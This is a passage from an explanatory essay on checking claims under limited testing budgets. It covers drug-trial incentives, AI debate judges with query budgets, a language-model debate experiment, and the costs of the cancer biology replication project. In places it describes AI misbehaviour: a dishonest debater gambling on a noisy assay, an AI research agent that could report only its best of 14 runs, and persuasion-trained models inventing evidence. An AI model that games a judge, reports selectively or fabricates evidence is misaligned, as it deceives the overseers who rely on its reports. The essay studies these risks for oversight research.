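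Later papers relax other assumptions. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies companies that care about risk as well as average profit. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets the company choose the size of its trial. If the drug is worse than existing treatments, the company does best with the smallest trial allowed, since extra patients cost money and make a lucky result less likely. A minimum trial size works partly as an entry fee. The paper also counts the good drugs that a strict test keeps out because their markets are small. In its data on three major categories of drugs, a 5% threshold fitted median revenues well.

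### Fourteen tries

A company could also run several trials and report only a success. If it runs 14 independent trials of a useless drug at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The regulator sees a result that a useless drug would produce in only 5% of trials, but the company had about an even chance of getting such a result to show the regulator.

Tetenov points out that if a company pays the full cost of every trial, repeating a trial that loses money on average doesn't make it profitable. With a reward of 100, a 5% chance of success and a cost of 6, the company loses 1 on average per try, however many it makes. With a cost of 4, it gains 1 on average per try and should continue until it succeeds.

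Repeats do much more damage when they are cheap. Suppose one trial measures 14 unrelated outcomes and the company may report whichever one succeeds. The company then has a 51% chance of passing, so with a reward of 100 the gamble would be profitable even if the trial cost 50. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that regulators should correct for the number of hypotheses to the extent that testing more of them costs nothing extra. The right correction is close to dividing the test level by the number of hypotheses if the whole cost is fixed, and no correction is needed if the cost rises in proportion to that number. With 14 outcomes and a fixed cost of 4, each outcome would need a test level of about 0.29%.

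Preregistration requires a company to record its hypothesis, main outcome and analysis in a dated public entry before collecting data, so it can't later pick the best of 14 outcomes and present it as the main one. If companies must register every trial and they report the results, the regulator can also count the failures. But Kaplan found that results took longer on average to become public than the legal limit of one year. Preregistration also doesn't stop a company from openly gambling on one trial, and it doesn't correct a biased measurement.

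### Looking at the data early

A company can get many chances at success from one trial by checking the results as they come in and stopping when they look good. If each check uses an ordinary 5% significance test, ten evenly spaced checks raise the false-positive rate to about 19%. With unlimited checks and patients, a false positive is practically certain.

A preregistered plan can prevent this by fixing the number of patients and allowing only one analysis. But stopping early can save money and get a good drug to patients sooner, so statisticians have designed tests that stay valid however often the company checks the results.

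These tests can use a running score like the one Zhang and colleagues proposed for human checkers. Suppose one patient in each pair takes the drug and the other takes a placebo. If the drug is useless, the patient on the drug does better in half of the pairs. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.2 when the patient on the drug does better and by 0.8 when the other patient does. These factors average 1 for a useless drug, so the chance that its score ever reaches 20 is again at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the score after every pair and stop whenever it likes. A drug that wins 60% of the pairs would reach 20 after about 150 pairs on average.

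Statisticians call such a score an e-process. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses e-processes to extend the deterrence condition to trials that a company can stop at any time. When the company receives its whole reward at the end, the contract deters useless drugs under every stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

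The regulator can also pay the reward in stages, for example by allowing limited sales after early evidence. A useless drug reaches a score of *a* with probability at most 1/*a*, so a payment of *r* at that score gives its maker at most *r*/*a* on average. The contract still deters useless drugs if these limits add up to no more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of 4, the regulator could allow sales worth 30 when the score reaches 10 and another 50 when it reaches 50, since 30/10 + 50/50 = 4. Chugg and colleagues assume that the company pays only to enter, not for each round of data.

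The running score protects against repeated looks at the data within one trial, but a company could still abandon a disappointing trial, start another with a fresh score of 1 and report only the second. Registration would expose the abandoned trial.

### A debater that can demand a test

These papers don't discuss AI debate, so applying their condition to debate is an inference. Suppose the winner of a debate earns 1 and the loser earns −1. Alice knows that her compound doesn't block urease and expects to lose. The protocol lets her demand one assay that decides the debate, and the assay gives the wrong result one time in ten. Winning instead of losing would raise her payoff by 2, so demanding the assay raises her expected payoff by 0.2.

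A drug company pays for its own trial, but Alice pays for an assay only if the protocol charges her. If the assay is free to her, she has an incentive to demand it in every debate she is about to lose. Over a thousand such debates, she would win about 100 with false claims, and the judge would spend $200,000 on assays at $200 each.

The developers could subtract a fee from her reward whenever she demands a test. Any fee above 0.2 would deter her when she knows her claim is false. If her claim were true, the assay would confirm it 90% of the time and demanding the test would be worth 1.8 before the fee, so she would still gain from defending her claim at any fee below 1.8. With a fee of 1, she gains from demanding the test only if she thinks her claim is more likely true than false.

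The right fee depends on how likely this false claim is to pass. If Alice knows that her compound clumps and will make the assay read yes in nearly every well, the demand is worth almost 2 to her. A fee high enough to deter her would also deter honest debaters, so the judge needs a better assay. The fee also has to outweigh whatever Alice gains from winning. If she wants the claim accepted for some reason beyond the training reward, the developers may set the fee too low, just as a regulator might underestimate the market for a drug.

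Unreported repeats are a particular risk when the experiment consists of running code. An AI research agent could easily train the same network from 14 random starting points and report only the best result. Developers who control the datacentre can record every run automatically, which would give them a complete register without relying on the agent to report its failures.

In a debate, Alice's opponent, Bob, may also expose the gamble. He can tell the judge how often the assay misreads, or pay for a repeat when he knows that Alice's result is wrong. If the repeat decides the debate, Alice wins only if the assay misreads twice in a row, which happens 1% of the time when the errors are independent. Her demand is then worth only 0.02, so a much smaller fee would deter her.

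But if repeats were free, Bob could also gamble by demanding one after every correct result and hoping for a misreading. That gamble is also worth 0.2 to him, while exposing a false result is worth 1.8. With a fee between those amounts, he gains by demanding a repeat when he knows the first result is wrong and loses when he knows it is right.

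## A language-model test of small query budgets

Most of the theorems and economic models assume that a judge draws the right conclusion from a test result. In 2026, an independent researcher tested language-model judges with small budgets of checks and found that judges who could make one or two checks made more mistakes than judges who could make none.

### Three invented continents

The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, including their states, political systems and history. Since the places didn't exist, no judge could have read about them in training. The researcher then generated 106 questions that each required combining several facts and left some room for argument. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

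One question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The correct answer is that it strengthened the Compact, which had to learn to smelt iron and by the sixth year was producing more iron than it had ever produced bronze, while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer is that it weakened the Compact, which lost its tin supply and had to develop an inferior substitute, while the Confederacy kept control of the passes.

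Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, debated each question with access to the full description. Each made three statements. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and it had access only to the transcript. Before ruling, it could query an oracle about whether the text supported specific assertions from the debate. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model with access to the description. Its instructions were to answer "yes" if the text supported the assertion, "no" if the text contradicted it and "not addressed" if the text did neither.

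With three debates per question there were 318 transcripts, and both judges ruled on all of them with budgets of 0, 1, 2 and 5 queries. The 70B judge also ruled on 39 transcripts with a budget of 20. The 8B judge ran out of context window when it tried to ask that many. The dishonest debater won this often (the counts follow from the published percentages):

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
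|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% (6 of 318) | 18.6% (59 of 318) |
| 1 | 8.8% (28 of 318) | 21.4% (68 of 318) |
| 2 | 9.4% (30 of 318) | 26.1% (83 of 318) |
| 5 | 5.3% (17 of 318) | 23.0% (73 of 318) |
| 20 | 0.0% (0 of 39) | not tested |

Both judges did worst with two queries, when each chose the wrong side in 24 more debates than it had with none.

### How a check misled the judge

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries and wrongly with them. Most of these reversals had one of two causes.

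In about 60% of the 70B judge's reversals, the honest debater had made a true or nearly true claim, and the oracle denied it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text says that the Directorate paid but doesn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

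About 80% of the 8B judge's reversals instead happened because the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that this debater had the better case. In the blockade debate, for example, the judge might ask whether the Confederacy kept control of the passes. If the oracle says yes, it confirms a statement by the dishonest debater, but the Confederacy could have held every pass and still lost most of its tolls.

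Other work suggests that the oracle's false denials weren't a fluke. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used a Llama 3.3 70B model to check claims against tables. The model often marked a claim false merely because a number was rounded, until the prompt allowed for rounding. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language-model judges generally under-use the neutral verdicts their instructions allow. But models can also err in the other direction. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), ten models judged claims using the same evidence. The reference answers marked 215 of the claims as supported or refuted, and each model left between 8% and 38% of those undecided. The models often abstained on the same claims, so asking a second model wouldn't always have helped.

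The oracle in the Llama experiment ran at a temperature of zero, which means the model always picked its most likely next word. Its errors were therefore bias, and repeating a query would probably have produced the same wrong answer.

A better oracle would probably remove much, but perhaps not all, of the harm to the 70B judge. If false denials caused 60% of the 24 extra losses at two queries, removing them would leave about 16 losses in total, or 5%, compared with 1.9% with no queries.

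The judge overvalued these facts partly because of the procedure. In the Llama experiment, the judge chose the queries itself and had no rule for what to conclude from an answer. In the one-query protocol, an honest opponent would never use the deciding check on a true statement about mountain passes.

The experiment also couldn't show whether checks deter lying, as they should in the theoretical protocols, because the researcher reused the same transcripts at every budget. The debaters' arguments were the same whether the judge had five queries or none.

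### How much 106 questions can show

The 318 debates cover 106 questions, and the three debates on each question are not independent because they use the same facts and the same two answers. A cautious analysis can treat them as 106 cases, which would be right if the three debates on a question always ended the same way. For the 70B judge, the increase from no queries to two is then 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 13.7. For the 8B judge the increase is also 7.5 points, but the interval runs from about −3.6 to 18.7. These intervals don't account for the judge reading the same transcripts at each budget, and a paired analysis could narrow them. The evidence that one or two queries hurt the judge's performance is reasonable for the larger judge and weaker for the smaller one. The 70B judge's result with five queries is compatible with no harm.

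The perfect score with 20 queries is even less certain. If the 39 debates were independent, the true loss rate could be as high as about 7% despite zero losses. If they came from 13 questions, and debates on the same question always had the same outcome, the true rate could be as high as 21%. A judge that lost 1.9% of debates, as the 70B judge did without any queries, would have about an even chance of losing none of 39.

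The 70B judge also had very little room to improve. Without queries it got 312 verdicts right and six wrong, so there were 52 times as many correct verdicts for a check to spoil as wrong ones to fix. This success rate is surprising for a judge that knew nothing about the continents. The debates may have been very informative, or the correct answers may have been recognisable without them. For example, the correct answer to the blockade question contains a date and a percentage, and the wrong answer contains neither. The experiment didn't include a condition in which the judge saw the two answers without a debate, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

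The models were also small and old by late 2026, and the researcher chose them partly because they were cheap to run. The researcher doubts that the oracle's false denials reveal anything deep about debate, and expects judges to overvalue facts less often as they improve. But people also misread fact checks and trust speakers who get irrelevant details right. The researcher and a collaborator have proposed a follow-up with a better oracle, larger models, and dishonest debaters that write several drafts and choose the most convincing one.

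### Other tests of a checking budget

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between actual language models need as few queries as their theory predicts. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure something close to a checking budget, but they give it to a model solving a problem, a verifier working alone or the debaters.

*MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on combinatorial puzzles that they can use code to solve. It recorded each model's work over eight rounds of tool use, then calculated what the model would have scored if stopped earlier. Llama 3.3 70B reached its full score after two rounds, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made much of their progress after the fourth. If judges behave like solvers, which nobody has shown, query budgets of one, two and five would be too small to reveal what newer models can do with evidence. Models that knew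 their limit in advance might also plan better and score higher than these calculations.

Models can plan poorly even when they know their limit, though. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave models explicit budgets for tool calls. Most made fewer calls when each call cost more, but they systematically exceeded their budgets, and under tight budgets they were poor at choosing the most useful calls. An experimenter therefore has to enforce the budget rather than rely on the model to stay within it.

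*AgentV-RL* (2026) comes closer to a judge with a laboratory, since its model checks mathematical answers and may run Python up to three times per answer. Access to Python improved the model's accuracy on two sets of problems, although a version without Python was already substantially more accurate than the base model. The model ran Python 1.60 times on average when its verdict was right and 1.34 times when it was wrong. This difference doesn't show that more runs would have corrected the mistakes, because the model chose when to run Python and may have done so more often on problems it already understood.

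In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), researchers varied whether the debaters had a calculator, but the judge never had one.

Access to the whole source clearly helps. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) asked language-model judges whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a more capable judge hardly improved the score without the document. These judges had no debaters to inform them, which may explain why they did so much worse than Llama's 70B judge did without queries. But the result fits the idea that seeing one or two isolated facts caused the trouble in the Llama experiment, and that a judge with most of the text would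 do well.

Comparisons between debate and a single judge often mix the effect of debate with the effect of extra computation. In three runs of *VeRA* (2026), debate reduced the average number of wrong mathematical answers accepted from 24.7 to 3.0, and of correct answers rejected from 27.7 to 21.0. However, debate used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) controls for computation better by comparing a procedure with several roles, called the Tribunal, with a vote that uses a similar amount of text (about 17,000 and 19,000 tokens per claim, respectively). The Tribunal reached a decision on 166 of 300 claims and was right on 78% of those. A single judge working from the same evidence decided 203 and was right on 75% of those, so the extra roles mostly made the system decide less often.

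### Judges who could check nothing

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people and language models on scientific claims in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, for example that the Joint European Torus had set a fusion record or that it had failed to produce any fusion. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Neither the judges nor the debaters could look anything up.

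Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above guessing. Hearing from a single advocate didn't help them. Among the language models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So additional material can make a weak judge less accurate even when no oracle is involved.

Carro and colleagues also examined how a judge's starting belief affects its use of evidence. They instructed the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to begin with either a correct or an incorrect general view of each topic. After the debates, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct view and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the incorrect one. They had told it both to answer from the assigned view and to revise that view if given good reasons, so it may have kept to the view partly because it was following instructions.

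Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the facts were probably in their language models' training data, whereas the Llama judges' training data contained nothing about the invented continents. The two experiments are therefore hard to compare directly, and neither shows how a human judge would use a small budget of checks.

Some judges may not examine evidence much even when told to. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a critic assess a proposed solution to a problem in code, logic or mathematics before a weaker model judged it. The critic was free to agree with the solution. Debate improved the verdicts for most pairs of models. But for one pair from the Qwen family, the judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic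 was wrong. Some of the gap must arise because critics are wrong more often on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were largely accepting the critic's assessment without checking it, despite prompts to verify the solution themselves. The weakest judges summarised the arguments and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they tried to check them.

### A fair test with real experiments

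A fair test must let the budget affect the debate, so the debaters should know before they speak how many experiments the judge can request, and researchers should train them to win under that budget. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, show how much training could change a debater's behavior. They rewarded small models for persuading a simulated juror to convict defendants in historical London trials. When the juror was hard to convince, training raised the amount of evidence the models invented from about one piece per trial to more than six. These models had no opponent and the juror could not request checks, so the natural next experiment is to add an opponent and checks and see whether the models stop inventing evidence.

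The judge needs training as well. In a rerun of the pixel game, debate beat a single advocate by 5 to 23 percentage points when the judge was trained only on random pixels, but it had no meaningful advantage when the judge was trained on the games it would see.

The test should also compare experiments chosen by the judge, by the opponent and at random. A control group of judges could receive true but irrelevant results, which would separate the value of the information from the effect of seeing any result. Another group could spend the same money on more computation. In the Llama experiment both debaters knew every fact, so researchers should include debates in which the debaters know only some of the results, or none.

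Finally, the researchers need enough questions and must know the right answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dishonest wins from 10% to 5%, they would need about 430 independent questions for each budget. If the judge bought two assays per question at $200 each, testing one budget would cost $172,000. If each question depended on twelve claims like those about urease, assaying every claim once to establish the right answers would cost about $1 million, before any repeats to catch errors.

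Code runs are a sensible place to start because the researchers can easily establish the truth. For laboratory work, they could use archived assays with many repeats and let the judge request individual readings, each counting against its query budget. The readings would contain real noise and bias, and the researchers wouldn't have to run new assays.

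## Replicating cancer biology: what checking published claims cost

Archived readings are cheap because somebody has already paid for them. Without an archive, a judge has to commission new experiments. From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology paid laboratories to repeat published experiments. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit, ran the project with Science Exchange, an online marketplace for laboratory services. Like the judge in a debate, the project could afford to test only a few claims, and it needed help from the researchers who had made them.

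### From 193 experiments to 50

In *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, Errington, Iorns and colleagues (2014) announced a plan to repeat selected experiments from 50 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. They picked the papers by citations and readership, leaving out any that reported only genomics, proteomics or other high-throughput work. Three papers were impossible to replicate, so they added others, for a final sample of 53. Fifty of these had appeared in the *Nature*, *Cell* and *Science* families of journals. From each paper they chose experiments that supported the main conclusions and that the project could afford, 193 in all.

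The journal *eLife* reviewed each plan as a Registered Report, a format in which reviewers approve the methods and analysis before laboratory work begins. Once the results are in, they check that the researchers followed the plan, and they are supposed to ignore whether the original claim held up.

The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, trace what happened to the rest:

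| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Selected from the 53 papers | 193 |
| Still planned after exchanges with the original authors | 110 |
| Submitted to *eLife* for review | 97 |
| Accepted | 87 |
| Started in the laboratory | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

More than half of the losses came at the first step, when the team asked the original authors for data, materials and missing details. Other losses were due to money. Grens reports in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that the organisers had expected each paper to cost $25,000 to $35,000, but the figure was closer to $40,000, so they cut the list from 50 papers to 37. *Effort to Reproduce Cancer Studies Scales Down to 18 Papers*, by Kwon, reports a later cut. The team gave up some feasible experiments to finish those that were further along. Eleven papers had an approved plan but never got a complete set of results. According to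 *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, four of them reached the laboratory but produced no outcomes.

The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment. Fifty experiments at that price come to $2.65 million, or roughly $115,000 for each of the 23 papers, which is more than three times the top of the original estimate. The urease assays in earlier examples cost an invented $200 each, so one of these experiments would pay for 265 of them. (The comparison is a little unfair, since the plans for animal experiments called for 30 animals on average.)

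It took 197 weeks on average to get from choosing a paper to having the results accepted for publication. Writing the plan and getting it accepted took 49 weeks, preparation 12, laboratory work 90, and analysis, writing and review 46. At that pace, a judge whose second experiment depended on the result of the first would wait more than seven years for both.

### What the original authors had to supply

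None of the papers described an experiment fully enough for the team to repeat it without asking questions. Seventeen experiments needed only a few clarifications, but 99 needed moderate to extreme clarification. Some papers left out how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse, or on which days they took measurements.

The team also wanted the original data to calculate how large each effect had been and how many samples a repeat would need. At least some data were publicly available for four of the 193 experiments. When the team asked, authors sent raw data for another 31 and summaries for 27. The team got no data for the remaining 131 and had to estimate many of the figures from the heights of bars in published graphs.

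For 136 experiments, the team asked the original authors for a cell line, antibody, animal or other key material that it couldn't buy or get from a repository. The authors offered to share materials for 94 of these experiments. In one case they agreed to send a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but after more than a year the two institutions still hadn't settled the legal agreement for the transfer. The team remade the plasmid from scratch, which added time and cost.

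Errington and colleagues rated the original authors as extremely helpful for 51 experiments and as not at all helpful, or unresponsive, for 61. Some authors questioned the value of replication and declined to assist. The size of the request was only weakly related to how helpful the authors were (a correlation of −0.20), so long lists of questions don't seem to explain most of the unhelpfulness.

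Researchers may not reply because they have changed jobs or lost old files, so their silence doesn't mean that a claim is false. But it leaves the claim untested, and the project had no way to penalise them for it. A judge in a debate, however, can rule against a debater that withholds what a test needs.

Even with materials and an approved protocol, 51 of the 76 experiments that the team started needed changes to the protocol. The team could make all the necessary changes in 21 of those 51 and none in 12.

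One of the successful repairs was to an experiment testing a drug for a blood cancer. The team planned to inject mice with tumour cells that glow, wait until the glow reached a set brightness, and then give the drug. The mice became ill, but the glow never appeared, so the team could not begin treatment. They selected the brightest cells, ran a pilot study to find better timing, and then carried out the test.

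In another experiment, on brain tumours, at least 80% of the cells had to carry an added gene before the main test could start. The team tried new cells, new plasmids and changes that the original authors suggested, but it never reached 80% and eventually stopped because costs kept rising. It therefore learned nothing directly about the original claim that killing a certain type of cell makes these tumours shrink. The original method may not work as published, or the replicators may have missed something.

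### Seven criteria for the same result

In *Making sense of replications*, Nosek and Errington (2017) ask which results should count as "the same". There is no agreed answer, so Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, used seven. The 50 experiments contained 158 separate effects, such as a drug's influence on tumour size and on survival. The original authors had interpreted 136 as real effects and 22 as showing no effect. For the effects that the papers reported as numbers, the replications did this well:

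| Criterion | Original claimed an effect | Original claimed no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 80 of 101 (79%) | Not applicable |
| Same direction and statistically significant (or not significant, if the original claimed no effect) | 42 of 97 (43%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Original effect size inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 17 of 97 (18%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Replication effect size inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 42 of 97 (43%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
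| Replication effect size inside the original's 95% prediction interval | 56 of 97 (58%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Replication effect at least as large as the original | 3 of 97 (3%) | Not applicable |
| Pooled data from both experiments support the original claim | 60 of 97 (62%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The first criterion is easy to meet, because chance alone would produce an effect in the right direction half the time. The second is stricter, but if the original effect sizes had been accurate, about 87% of the replications should have met it, twice as many as actually did. Seven effects were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

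The three criteria based on intervals differ mainly in which study's uncertainty they use. The replications generally had more samples, so their confidence intervals were narrower and seldom included the original effect size. A prediction interval is the range in which a new result should fall 95% of the time, given the original data. It is wider than a confidence interval because it also allows for random error in the new result. Errington and colleagues point out that a more uncertain original finding is harder for a replication to contradict. A debater could exploit this by keeping its claims vague. The judge can prevent this by making the debater state an effect size and a margin of error, and by choosing the criterion before anyone runs the test.

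A replication counted as successful if it met most of the five criteria that apply to both kinds of claim. By that standard, 40% of the claimed effects and 80% of the claims of no effect replicated, for a total of 51 of 112, or 46%.

The median claimed effect was also 85% smaller in the replications, at 0.43 compared with 2.96 in the original experiments. Errington and colleagues measured each effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual samples vary.

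Animal experiments succeeded in 3 of 25 cases under the second criterion, compared with 39 of 72 for other experiments. But the effects shrank by similar proportions, 84% in animal experiments and 78% in the others. The animal effects were originally smaller, so after shrinking they were more likely to be indistinguishable from noise.

### Reading a failed replication

A replication can fail because the original claim was false. It can also fail by chance, because the replicators made a mistake, or because the effect depends on a condition that nobody has identified.

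A replication with few samples can miss a small but real effect by chance. The project aimed for at least an 80% probability of detecting an effect as large as the original. That takes four samples per group for an effect size of 2.96 and about 86 per group for an effect size of 0.43. With only six per group, a real effect of 0.43 would produce a significant result in the right direction about one time in ten.

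Suppose a judge is 50% confident in a claim before the test. If the claim is that the effect has its published size, and the test would detect such an effect 87% of the time, a failure to detect it reduces the judge's confidence to about 12%. If the claim is only that there is an effect of 0.43, and the test has six samples per group, the same failure reduces the judge's confidence only to about 48%, even though the test costs just as much.

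Errington and colleagues checked whether many of the failed replications had only just missed significance, which would suggest that they had missed real effects. A statistical test found no clear difference between the spread of the results and the spread expected if none of the effects existed (*p* = 0.127). This fits the view that most of the failures were correct, but it can't rule out small effects that the experiments had little chance of detecting.

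Arguments about missing conditions tended to start once the results were known. One replication tested whether a class of drugs is especially effective against Ewing's sarcoma, a cancer that mostly affects children and young adults. The team couldn't get all the original cell lines, so it proposed substitutes from the same disease. *eLife* invited at least one original author to take part in each review, and nobody who reviewed this plan raised a concern about the substitutes. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers argued that the different cell lines might explain the result. They also said the timing might have hidden the effect, although the original experiment had used the same timing.

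The reviewers wanted the team to call the result inconclusive. The team refused because nobody had tested the reviewers' suggestions, but listed them as possible explanations. This seems like a good rule for a judge too, because an explanation for a failed test is a new claim that might cost another $53,000 to check. A judge could ask both debaters for their objections before running an experiment and charge for any test that a late objection makes necessary.

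*From the Catastrophic Objective Irreproducibility of Cancer Research* notes that some of the original authors also criticised the project's assessment of their work. Critics of an earlier replication project in psychology had raised a more general objection, that only the original researchers have the skill to make a delicate experiment work. Errington and colleagues reply that a later study repeated some of the disputed psychology experiments with protocols that experts and original authors had helped to revise, and the results replicated no better. They also say they used original materials whenever they could and hired laboratories with suitable expertise.

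Their own data give the objection little support. Replications did not consistently succeed more often when the original authors had shared materials or given better advice. But the sample was small, and cancer biology experiments can require skills, such as growing tumours, that psychology experiments don't, so the skill of the original laboratory could still explain some of the failures. Errington and colleagues accept that they can't rule out errors in their own work.

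A successful replication also has limits, since it repeats any bias that the two experiments share. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare laboratory research to a diagnostic machine that selects which treatments go on to clinical trials. They think the project shows that the machine advances many findings that don't replicate, but leaves open how often it fails to advance real effects. For a judge, this is the difference between soundness and completeness, because repeating published successes reveals false claims that were published but very little about true claims that researchers abandoned.

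### Three laboratories for each claim

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, launched in 2018, addressed chance and laboratory error differently, by planning to repeat each of 60 to 100 experiments from Brazilian papers in at least three laboratories. According to eLife's *Scientists poised to study reproducibility of Brazilian biomedical research*, the Serrapilheira Institute gave it a million reais, or about $275,000, and the organisers expected results in 2021.

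Running 60 to 100 experiments in three laboratories each makes 180 to 300 runs, so the grant allowed between $917 and $1,528 per run, a small fraction of what the cancer project spent. Part of the difference is probably because the laboratories already had staff and equipment. The grant figure was also a budget written before the work began, and the cancer project's early budget turned out to be far too low.

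A judge can learn much more from three laboratories than from one. Suppose each has an 87% chance of confirming a true claim and a 2.5% chance of confirming a false one. If their errors are independent, a majority of the three will confirm a true claim 95% of the time and a false one about 0.2% of the time. If one laboratory disagrees with the other two, the judge also has a reason to look for a difference between the laboratories before rejecting the claim.

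### What robots can speed up

Automated laboratories now run some kinds of experiment far faster than the project's contractors could. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a system that connects OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The experiments were on cell-free protein synthesis, in which machinery taken from cells makes protein in a liquid mixture. GPT-5 designed the experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 interpreted the data and planned the next round. The system cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result and raised the yield per litre by 27%.

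R&D World reported in February 2026 that the system had run 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day. At $53,000 each, these would have cost $1.9 billion, so the price per run must have been far lower. The reported $422 per gram is the cost of making the protein, not the price of an experiment. A judge also can't infer from a cheaper protein how often the robots' readings are wrong. Measuring that would take separate tests on known samples.

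People still did some of the work. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against crediting the AI with all the gains.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of the life sciences is iteration, or repeatedly trying something and adjusting it. This was certainly one of the cancer project's problems. Robots could have tried many ways of getting an added gene into 80% of a batch of cells in the time a technician tried a few, though possibly none would have worked.

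Automation also helps with missing descriptions if a machine ran the original experiment, because its instructions record the volumes, times and temperatures, and another laboratory with the same equipment can run them again. It helps less with existing papers whose methods people wrote up by hand. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by choosing claims that suit the machine. According to the University of Cambridge, one team used software to narrow more than 12,000 papers on breast cancer cells down to 74, then tested these with a "robot scientist" called Eve and found 22 (30%) reproducible. In a debate, the opponent would not necessarily pick a claim that Eve could test.

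Several of the project's obstacles would remain even with automated laboratories. Robots can't get authors to answer emails, get two universities to sign an agreement, or make tumours grow faster in mice. Finding a laboratory was not a serious delay, since contractors sent quotes within six days on average. If automation had reduced the 90 weeks of laboratory work to nothing, the average replication would still have taken 107 weeks.

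The 36,000 experiments were also variations on one kind of reaction. A judge settling 60 unrelated claims needs up to 60 different protocols, and someone has to design and check each one.

### The bill for 1, 60 and 300 experiments

Sixty and 300 are close to the numbers of tests, 58 and 293, that came up earlier for a three-level argument whose claims each rest on a vote among 99 smaller ones. Multiplying each price by the number of experiments gives:

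| Price per experiment | 1 | 60 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer project: $53,000 | $53,000 | $3.18 million | $15.9 million |
| Brazilian plan, three laboratories: $2,750 to $4,583 | $2,750 to $4,583 | $165,000 to $275,000 | $825,000 to $1.38 million |
| Brazilian plan, one laboratory: $917 to $1,528 | $917 to $1,528 | $55,000 to $92,000 | $275,000 to $458,000 |
| Invented urease assay: $200 | $200 | $12,000 | $60,000 |

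A drug company that already spends $30 million or more on a pivotal trial could afford any of these. For most other questions, 300 experiments at the cancer project's price would cost more than the answer is worth. Running each of the 293 tests 15 times, as the judge had to do earlier with a noisy assay, would raise the cost to $233 million at $53,000 per run.

If no experiment depended on another's result, the judge could run all 300 in parallel, and they might take no longer than one. The cancer project used 48 providers. A machine that runs 200 experiments a day could finish 300 in a day and a half if they were all of a kind it was already set up to do.

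These figures hold only if every experiment the judge selects produces a result. In the cancer project, only 50 of 193 did. At that rate, a judge would have to select about 232 experiments to complete 60, and 1,158 to complete 300. Selecting more experiments makes up for the losses only if the losses are random. In the cancer project, the original authors' responses partly determined which experiments had to be dropped. A dishonest debater with the same influence could withhold materials for exactly the claims it knew to be false.
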